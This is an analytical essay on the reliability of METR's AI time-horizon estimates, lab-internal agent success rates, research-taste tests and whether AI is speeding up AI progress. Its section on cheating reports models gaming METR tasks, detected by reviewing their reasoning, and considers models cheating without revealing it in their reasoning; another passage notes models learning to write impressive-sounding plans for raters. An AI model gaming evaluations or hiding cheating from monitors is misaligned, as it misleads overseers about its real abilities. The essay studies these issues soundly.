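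The suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 solved only part of this problem. Its tasks are long enough that the best models no longer pass nearly all of them. But according to Faisal, most of the new human completion times are estimates, so the 27-hour figure depends on estimates even more than the earlier figures did. Random errors in those estimates would partly cancel out, but if METR's researchers tend to overestimate how long people take on long tasks, adding more of these tasks would not help.

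### Why the uncertainty grows as models improve

Suppose a model passes 80% of eight-hour tasks. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, its 50% time horizon would be 5.5 times that length, or 44 hours. If it passed 90%, the horizon would be 118 hours. With 31 long tasks, the difference between 80% and 90% is about three tasks. METR fits its curve to the whole suite, so three results would not move a real estimate this far, but estimates still become unstable when a model passes most of the long tasks, because a few results can change them substantially.

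Time Horizon 1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, which would help show where a model's success rate falls. The confidence interval therefore extends further above the estimate than below it.

Choices that hardly affect older models also begin to matter. METR's March 2026 correction to its curve fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry then tried other reasonable changes on Opus 4.6:

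| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Adjust for noise in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

When Barry removed a few careless failures on very short tasks, the model's 50% horizon fell by a quarter, to 9 hours, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell because those failures had flattened METR's whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

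Noise in the task lengths also tends to inflate the longest horizons. The tasks that look longest are often those whose length METR has overestimated. If METR records a 12-hour task as 24 hours, a model that completes it gets credit for 24. Barry could not remove the noise, so he added more, measured how much the horizon rose, and used that relationship to estimate what the horizon would be with no noise. In individual simulations, the added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%, so his adjusted figures are very uncertain. In a simpler test, he counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

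Nearly all of these results fall inside the 5.3-to-66-hour interval METR had already published for Opus 4.6. But most of the changes lowered the estimate, so METR's central figures for the best models of early 2026 were probably somewhat too high. Barry still thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

### Did METR time the right people?

Nathan Witkin, who wrote the critique in Transformer, thinks METR's human times are much too long. METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour. Only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed, so Witkin argues that most testers would have earned more by working slowly. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an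 answer.

Witkin's strongest evidence is METR's small comparison in which maintainers resolved issues in their own code 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors did. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon might replace only an hour or less of work by someone who knows the project. METR accepts that its times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because its testers, like the models, start with little context. It does not treat this as an error, since it wants to compare a model with a newcomer who has the same information.

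Other choices made the times too short. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis from November 2026 found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that people also succeed less often as tasks get longer, and so compares models with people's success rates at each length instead of requiring 50% throughout. On that basis, models would reach human level in about 2026 or 2027. The comparison probably favors the models, because METR's testers had little reason to persist with long tasks.

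If all of METR's times were wrong by the same factor, the horizons would be wrong but the growth rate would not change. ErnestScribbler tested such an error, as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's, and found that it shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of 3.6 months it would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. Random errors widened the confidence intervals by only 14%.

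Witkin rejects this defence because he doubts that the errors are the same at every task length. People with the right expertise might do long tasks far faster than METR's testers, but they could save little time on a ten-second task. The long tasks would then be shorter than METR thinks, and growth would be slower.

Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of METR's method, argued in a January 2026 clarification for METR that even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much, because the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. A 10,000-fold increase is 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks really took half as long as METR recorded, and the shortest times were right, 12.3 doublings would remain and the doubling time would be only 8% longer.

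Kwa's answer works less well for recent growth. An increase from one hour to 16 hours is only four doublings. If the same twofold error arose entirely within that range, three doublings would remain, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would rise to 4.8 months. Kwa mentions this problem. His colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out that, with so few baselines for long tasks, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025.

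A correction might not make growth slower, however. A few minutes spent reading instructions inflate a ten-minute task proportionally far more than a ten-hour one. Without those minutes, the short tasks would become shorter relative to the long ones, and the horizon would appear to grow faster. Witkin's evidence could therefore mean that growth is slower or faster than reported, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Another possibility is that stronger testers took on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on this.

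### Equal multiples are not equal steps

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian used METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 models to test the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI, mainly from which models passed it, and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time, instead of the straight line METR in effect assumes.

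Their curve rises fairly steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so doubling the time horizon does not always represent the same improvement. The flat stretch may be partly due to the time people spent reading instructions, which makes short tasks look longer without making them harder.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit. On average, the curve beat a straight-line version on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many from the GPT-4 era. Some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the curve and the straight line nearly coincided, so the correction changes the earlier points in the trend more than the latest ones.

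They also warn that the relationship could become flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, where they had no tasks. If difficulty barely rises between 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement could produce a very large jump in the horizon. The November suite's longer tasks could help settle this, but only if METR's estimates of their length are accurate.

Lewis (2026) raises a more general objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning a scale on which one unit always represents the same amount. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but no one knows whether two equal gains on a benchmark are equal gains in capability. A benchmark can show roughly which of two models is better but not by how much, so in his view it cannot settle whether capability is growing exponentially or slowing down.

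Suppose a lab cares about how many of its projects an agent could finish alone, and nearly all of them take a person more than a week. A model's horizon could double five times, from one hour to 32, and that number would barely change. The next few doublings could change the lab's work completely. The line on METR's chart would be straight throughout, while a chart of finished projects would be flat for years and then rise sharply.

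Lewis's argument is a good reason not to read the METR chart as a measure of general capability. It is less damaging to Kwa's claim about how fast the horizon is growing and when it might reach a month of human work. Hours form a proper scale, and a forecast that models will complete month-long tasks by a certain date can be checked without an agreed measure of capability. Kwa also says that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can automate, so he and Lewis disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

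Nguyen and Fithian's results complicate Kwa's defence. They gave each model a single score for its ability at METR's tasks, as a capability index does. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR may have been measuring a general ability at software tasks and expressing it in hours that are only approximately right.

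### Tidy tasks and lenient scoring

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that decides whether the result is correct. The task environment rarely changes while the model works, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. In a 2025 study, Kwa, West and colleagues listed 16 ways in which real work tends to be messier, and used the list to score each task longer than a minute. No model passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this low success rate its main result. The study also found that success rates rose at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, which supports METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing but not its estimates of their length in hours.

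Automatic scoring can also pass work that people would not accept, as METR's study of SWE-bench Verified showed. Maintainers in that study rejected roughly half of the passing work. If they rejected half at every task length, a model could never succeed more than half the time, and it would have no meaningful 50% horizon.

Even under a milder standard, with maintainers rejecting only a quarter of the passing work, GPT-5 would have to pass the tests two-thirds of the time to succeed half the time. On METR's original curve, its horizon would fall from 2 hours 17 minutes to about an hour. This is only an illustration, since many of METR's tasks do not produce code that anyone has to maintain. The estimated doubling time would stay about the same if maintainers rejected a similar share of every model's work, but it would be wrong if newer models had become much better or worse at writing acceptable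 code.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) aims to score code by its maintainers' standards. Open-source maintainers write the criteria, and a solution that fails an essential one scores zero. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Solutions can earn partial credit, so this is not the share of its code that maintainers would merge. Cognition sells a coding agent and has an interest in showing what agents still get wrong, but its result fits METR's finding that models do much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

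According to Kwa, labs already train their models heavily on automatically scored tasks like METR's. To avoid overestimating how well the models perform in real jobs, METR would need test tasks more realistic than the labs' own training tasks, so better test design may not solve the problem.

In November 2026, METR added tasks that need human judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models are improving, though. METR rated the evaluation designs of models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best had been clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

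The 27-hour horizon excludes these tasks, so it does not show that models can do 27 hours of ordinary professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. Naam estimates that 80% horizons based on METR's chart are about 33 times as long as those he infers from OpenAI's internal data.

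### Cheating and leaked answers

When METR tested GPT-5, an AI reviewer read the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR counts the cases it catches as failures. Counting them as successes would introduce an error of 42% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is large for a single model but smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

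The remaining risk is cheating that nobody notices. METR searches its records with keywords and language models, and then several people check the suspicious runs. A model that cheats without mentioning it in its reasoning would be harder to catch. If newer models cheat more often or hide it better, their horizons would be increasingly overestimated, and the trend would look too steep. Counting detected cheating as failure, as METR does, can also make a horizon too short, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

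A model may also have seen the answers during training. Witkin found that about a third of the HCAST task groups he could identify in METR's original suite had public solutions, and almost two-thirds carried some risk that models had seen the tasks or their solutions. He argues that such exposure could have raised scores on some tasks and not others, which would distort the curve.

Barry tested this for METR on the newer suite, where about 15% of tasks are public. Removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, and some rose. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, mainly because of four public research tasks from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded on each of these tasks between 86% and 100% of the time, compared with between 0% and 50% for Opus 4.5.

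Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. These RE-Bench tasks reward optimisation, such as making a program faster, and the model is also unusually good at optimisation in other settings. Barry concludes that a handful of tasks can have a large effect. His test is good evidence that leaked answers did not create the trend, but it can't rule out that labs trained their models on very similar tasks.

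### The slope, the ranking and the hours

The slope of the trend is the best-supported claim. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which is hard to reconcile with Witkin's view that the chart "cannot be saved". The original suite and Time Horizon 1.1 also gave the same long-run doubling time, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that they share 155 tasks and so are not independent replications.

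Other benchmarks offer more independent support, and several also show exponential growth. Witkin replies in Transformer that many of these benchmarks have the same faults, including that human times are estimated, tasks are unrealistic and labs train their models to do well on them. This is a fair objection to using the benchmarks as evidence about ordinary work. But to explain the growth, the faults would have to produce a steady exponential trend on many different sets of tasks. It is more likely that models are improving quickly at verifiable work.

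The recent doubling time is less certain than the long-run one. Given the changes between suites and the missing baselines, a range of three to five months is safer than a precise figure of 3.6 months. The slope also describes only past growth. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable curves to METR's data and found that they fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

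Rankings are reliable when the gap between two models is large. An unusually easy task suite raises every model's horizon, so comparisons between models are more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Kwa nevertheless sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's. Without the public tasks, it was still longer, but well under twice as long.

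Model rankings seem to depend little on the choice of formula. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method and a different curve to a set of mathematical programming problems, and both ranked the models in nearly the same order. Rankings depend more on the choice of tasks. The model SWE-2 scored above Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon on the previous version of Cognition's benchmark but below both on the new one, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria.

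The number of hours is the least reliable of METR's results. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and METR had more suitable tasks for that model than for its successors. If the November 2026 figure is off by a factor of two, the true value could be anywhere from 13 to 54 hours, or from under two working days to well over a working week. Even an accurate figure would measure how long a newcomer takes on a well-specified task, so a manager deciding what to hand over to an agent would learn more from a trial on the team's own work.

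## How well do agents handle real research work inside the labs?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, without human help. That was twice the share in March, but well below what benchmarks suggest the best models can do. Agents are also weaker at deciding what to work on than at carrying out an experiment someone else has defined.

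### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

The figures come from OpenAI's November report and cover work that its researchers had actually handed to agents. The Rundown AI gives the success rates for two lengths of task:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine the agents' sessions, estimate how long a human would have needed for each task, and look for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded. Nobody timed a person on these tasks. This description comes from an earlier OpenAI report in September, and some details may have changed since. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, so many of the tasks were probably engineering.

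OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could greatly distort its published success rates. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome, and agents succeed at 32 of the other 70. The published rate would be 46%, but the true rate for all 100 tasks could be from 32% to 62%. Vague tasks seem the most likely to end without a clear result, so the published rates may mainly describe better-defined tasks.

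Counting only unaided successes understates how useful agents are. If a researcher answers one question during a six-hour job, the agent has still done nearly all the work. In the September data, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that finishes about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone may well meet that definition, even though it would leave most of those tasks unfinished or get them wrong without human help.

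### Easy work, hard work and a changing mix

Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Checking a training run means watching for signs of problems, such as a crashed machine or a model that has stopped improving. Inference code runs a finished model to produce answers. It has to be fast on many chips at once, and a change that helps in one place can cause trouble in another.

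With a gap that wide, the overall success rate can rise even if no agent improves. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, agents would succeed at about 36% of tasks when checks made up 20% of the total, and at about 47% when checks made up 40%.

The mix of tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents changed between January and August. They used agents notably more to monitor runs, which would raise the success rate. They also began to delegate more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower it, although sorting tasks by length removes some of that effect. The researchers may also have learned which jobs to keep for themselves and how to write better instructions.

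All this probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since the success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones within seven months. But it is unclear how much the models themselves improved. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the success rate for each kind of work in both months, then recalculating October's total with March's mix of work.

Researchers value agents despite the failures. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A failed attempt may take only a few minutes of a researcher's time to notice, though it still uses computing power. Udinmwen puts the highest bills for coding agents at $23,000 a day.

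### People still steer most of Google's code changes

In October 2026, AI was writing most of Google's production code, but about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both can be true because an engineer can steer a change without writing any of its code.

That leaves about 12% of changes that needed no such help. This isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI's figure covers tasks people chose to give to an agent, while Google's covers code changes in general, including any that engineers preferred to make themselves. A one-sentence correction also counts as steering, just as rewriting half the change does.

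Company rules can also affect the number. A company that required its engineers to approve an agent's plan before every change could report nearly 100% human involvement, however good its agents were. The 88% is therefore better evidence of how Google's engineers work today than of what its models could do alone.

### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

Three days after OpenAI published its report, Naam argued that such data contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He compared the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmarks would predict. He calculated the prediction by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's time horizons. The predicted length was 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

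He also made the comparison with the models that each company's data covered, and with the forecasts in the original *AI 2027* scenario:

| Source of the predicted 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| Matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check on the 12 minutes. Take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones, exactly one doubling apart. METR's logistic curve passes through both October results if its slope is

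β = ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65) ≈ 0.46.

The curve then crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Doing the same for March gives this comparison:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

So Naam's estimate for OpenAI is plausible, but his choice of the 80% horizon makes progress look slow. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Both 80% figures are also much less certain, because they lie far below the two-to-eight-hour range that the calculation used, and because gains on long tasks can keep them low by flattening the curve.

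### Three objections, and a problem with the clock

Naam lists three objections to his argument: the capability index might be the wrong starting point, Anthropic might be far ahead of the other labs, and some of the tasks might be impossible.

The conversion from the index seems to exaggerate the gap. Naam's 26.7 hours is close to the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured, but theirs is a 50% horizon. With a slope like GPT-5's, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. That is still about 25 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 33 times his figure for Google. The objection justifies dropping the ratios of 133 and 177, but the remaining gap is large, about the size he found with matching models.

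Matching the models also answers part of the objection about Anthropic, because it compares OpenAI's data with what benchmarks predict for OpenAI's own models. The rest of the objection depends on whether Anthropic's models do unusually well at real work. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two to three days.

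That success rate can't be compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic sorts sessions by how open-ended the problem is, not by how long it would take a person, and uses another copy of Claude to judge whether each one succeeded. A difficult project may also span several sessions, each counted separately.

Outsiders have little other information. METR saw much more of Anthropic's internal evidence in its October assessment, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter Grendel1209 (2026) doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI are far apart, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 is not much worse than Claude Opus 5.5. That comparison is only an impression, but it makes a thirtyfold difference in real work hard to believe. Naam wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would be the obvious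 way to find out how far apart the labs are.

Impossible tasks could badly distort an 80% horizon. Test designers try to remove broken problems, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. If a fifth of the delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80% of them.

If that was the case at OpenAI for every length of task, agents would have finished about 58% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 44% of the longer ones. On the same curve as before, the 80% horizon for possible tasks would be about 44 minutes instead of 16, still far below 5 hours. METR's benchmark horizons would need a similar correction, since ErnestScribbler found that they also lengthen once failed human attempts count.

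A difference in how METR and OpenAI measure human time may matter more than any of this. METR times newcomers to a project, who in its small comparison took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If the classifier's estimates assume an experienced OpenAI researcher, a 2.2-hour task might take one of METR's contractors 11 to 40 hours. METR's 27 hours falls inside that range, so the gap at 50% success could disappear. At 80%, OpenAI's 16 minutes would become 1.4 to 4.9 hours, compared with about 5 for METR.

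This conversion is very rough, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what its classifier assumed. Part of the gap is probably genuine, though. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, which OpenAI described as easier and more verifiable.

Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon does not mean a lab can leave an agent alone for three days. His broader claim, that the charts are wrong about how fast AI is improving, has less support. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew more slowly than METR's current trend but faster than METR's original one, though changes in the mix of tasks may have skewed that growth rate up or down.

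### Can models judge what is worth doing?

All of these success rates are for tasks that a person had already chosen. Anthropic uses "research taste" to mean skill at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, and it thinks people are still better at this.

METR's evaluation-design task comes close to testing this skill. None of the designs were useful to METR's staff, yet METR rated the newer models' work borderline above its bar, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

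The most likely explanation is that METR applied two standards. A design can be clear, feasible and competent enough to pass a quality bar without being one an evaluation team would want to use. Alternatively, the harsher verdict may have covered all the models and the better rating only the newest. But "not a single design" would include the newest models' work, so under either explanation those models had become much better at the task without yet producing anything METR needed.

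Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Those arguments probably came from the dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) used to test Opus 5.5 before release. No experiment can show how good such an argument is, so the test compares a model's ratings with people's ratings. A model may lose points because it reasons badly or because it disagrees with those people.

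In interviews, OpenAI's researchers similarly criticised their agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". When the company asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than agents at coming up with ideas.

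Anthropic has tried to measure how often models choose a better next research step than a human. It found 129 moments in real coding sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a detour that held up the work. Anthropic showed several models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. It chose Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and the newer Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

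Anthropic acknowledges that the 64% does not mean Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The company chose only moments when the researcher was about to go wrong, so a model could win by suggesting any reasonable alternative. Even so, in about a third of cases Mythos Preview's suggestion was no better than a step already known to be a detour. The test also leaves out every moment when the researcher chose well and Claude might have chosen badly. A random sample of moments would give a fairer comparison.

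The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models were tested on the same moments. There were only 129 moments, so chance could move each percentage by about eight points either way. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The judge may also rate suggestions higher when they resemble its own.

The gap between Claude and people was much larger on Anthropic's test of speeding up code. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

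The human figure is the time needed to reach a given speed, not the best a person could do. Still, a fourfold speedup requires halving the running time twice, and a 52-fold speedup almost six times. The later halvings are usually harder because the easy savings are gone.

Claude can also plan experiments of its own if someone supplies the goal and a way to keep score. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they closed,

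share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

The agents had around ten times as many working hours as two people have in a normal week, so the comparison favors them. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People chose the problem and decided how to score it, but the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so they did more than run tests that someone else had specified.

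### Why training favours fast, clear feedback

This pattern exists partly because labs rely on reinforcement learning, which needs many scored attempts. The code-speed test would suit it almost perfectly, because a program can run the new code, confirm that it still works and time it. If each attempt takes ten minutes to score, a single machine can score 144 a day.

It might take three months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice, which allows four results a year. A team makes hundreds of decisions in that time, and a failed project doesn't show which of them were mistakes. A project can also fail because of an unnoticed bug or succeed by luck, regardless of whether the idea was good.

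Labs can ask people or other models to rate a research plan, which is faster than waiting for the outcome. But the raters may disagree or be wrong, and a model may learn to write plans that sound impressive. Automatic checking avoids these problems, which may be why Epoch AI found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics.

Feedback does not fully explain how well agents perform. OpenAI's agents fail at most of the complex inference tasks, even though engineers can test inference code for speed and correctness. A likely reason is that this code belongs to a large private system with many requirements that no quick test covers. Anthropic's exercise, by contrast, uses a small program with a single number to improve.

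Labs may also find ways to speed up feedback on judgement. Anthropic's next-step test used old sessions whose outcomes were already known, so a judge could score a suggestion without waiting for the research to finish. A lab could train models on many moments from such sessions. But nobody tried the step the model suggested, so the judge has to guess where it would have led.

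## Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

AI is probably speeding up AI progress at Anthropic, though by much less than the growth in the company's code suggests. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. A month earlier, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

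### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose coding is 30% of the work in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole project:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

where *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. Here the result is 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.4. In a project of 100 hours, coding shrinks from 30 hours to three and everything else still takes 70, which makes 73 hours. A better coding agent could save only the last three.

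In a 100-hour project with 30 hours of coding, doubling the speed of the other work would save 35 hours, more than the 30 saved by making coding instant. If AI also made coding ten times faster, the project would take 38 hours, a speed-up of 2.6 times. If AI made all the work ten times faster, the project would take 10 hours. The overall pace can therefore change little while AI improves only at coding, then rise quickly once AI takes on the rest.

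Some of that 70% may not be human work at all. Researchers also wait for experiments to run, and a faster researcher does not make a chip faster. Suppose 30 of the 100 hours are waiting and 40 are other human work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results:

| What becomes ten times faster | Coding | Other human work | Waiting for experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
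| Nothing | 30 hours | 40 hours | 30 hours | 100 hours | none |
| Coding | 3 hours | 40 hours | 30 hours | 73 hours | 1.4 times |
| All human work | 3 hours | 4 hours | 30 hours | 37 hours | 2.7 times |
| Everything | 3 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours | 10 hours | 10 times |

Even if AI did all the human work instantly, the waiting would limit the speed-up to 3.3 times.

A fixed waiting time is too strict an assumption, because researchers with more time can design smaller experiments or make their code run more efficiently. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a formula that allows for some of this substitution, which Kwa uses:

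pace of progress = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes work by people and by AI, and compute means computing power. In Kwa's simplest calculation for Anthropic, researchers produce 2.83 times as much. If compute stayed the same, that would make progress 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the labour.

Under the same formula, other estimates of AI's effect on researchers also translate into smaller gains in overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic by the spring. A 1.6-fold gain across all research labour would make progress 1.3 times faster. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would make it 2.1 times faster.

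These results depend on exponents that nobody has measured precisely. Kwa's 2.83 would give a speed-up of 1.4 times if labour's exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.55, and 2.1 times if it were 0.7.

Compute is also growing. Kwa says it is tripling every year, which alone would raise the combined research input about 1.6-fold annually. In his example, compute grows eightfold in two years while AI raises researchers' output 3.5-fold. The formula then gives a pace 5.1 times the original, although AI's contribution by itself would only double it. Actual progress could speed up less if each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

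### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

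METR's access included benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place these models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees could start using them. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's records of how well they performed.

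METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen between March 2024 and that month. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
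| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as used to take nearly two. METR judged overall that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, based partly on the interviews and on evidence it could not publish. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa notes that most of the team, but not everyone, agreed.

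Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR measured how fast scores rose. A company can raise that rate by making each new model a bigger improvement on the same release schedule, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that new models are arriving twice as often.

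### How solid is the 1.9?

The 95% interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or the method. Brinsa reports that the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so there is little reason to prefer 1.9 based on the data alone.

That assumption matters because an index has no natural unit. Stretching the top of the scale would make each improvement by a recent model count for more points, so progress would seem to speed up even if the models were the same. Lewis's objection to assuming equal steps in capability is therefore stronger here than for the time horizon, which is measured in hours. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, which leaves fewer difficult tasks with which to place the newest models on the index.

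A single jump can also look like faster growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make this harder to argue because they continued the steeper trend. An earlier Anthropic document put the estimate at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9.

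METR's time horizons do not show a similar change. By the conversion Ho and colleagues found, an index rising 1.9 times as fast would cut the horizon's doubling time from 3.6 months to about 1.9 months. METR's November figure for public models was still 3.6 months. The two findings can both be right, since the horizon trend covers every developer and leaves out unreleased models, and a recent change may hardly affect a trend fitted over a longer period. But the horizon trend gives no sign that the whole industry has sped up as much as Anthropic.

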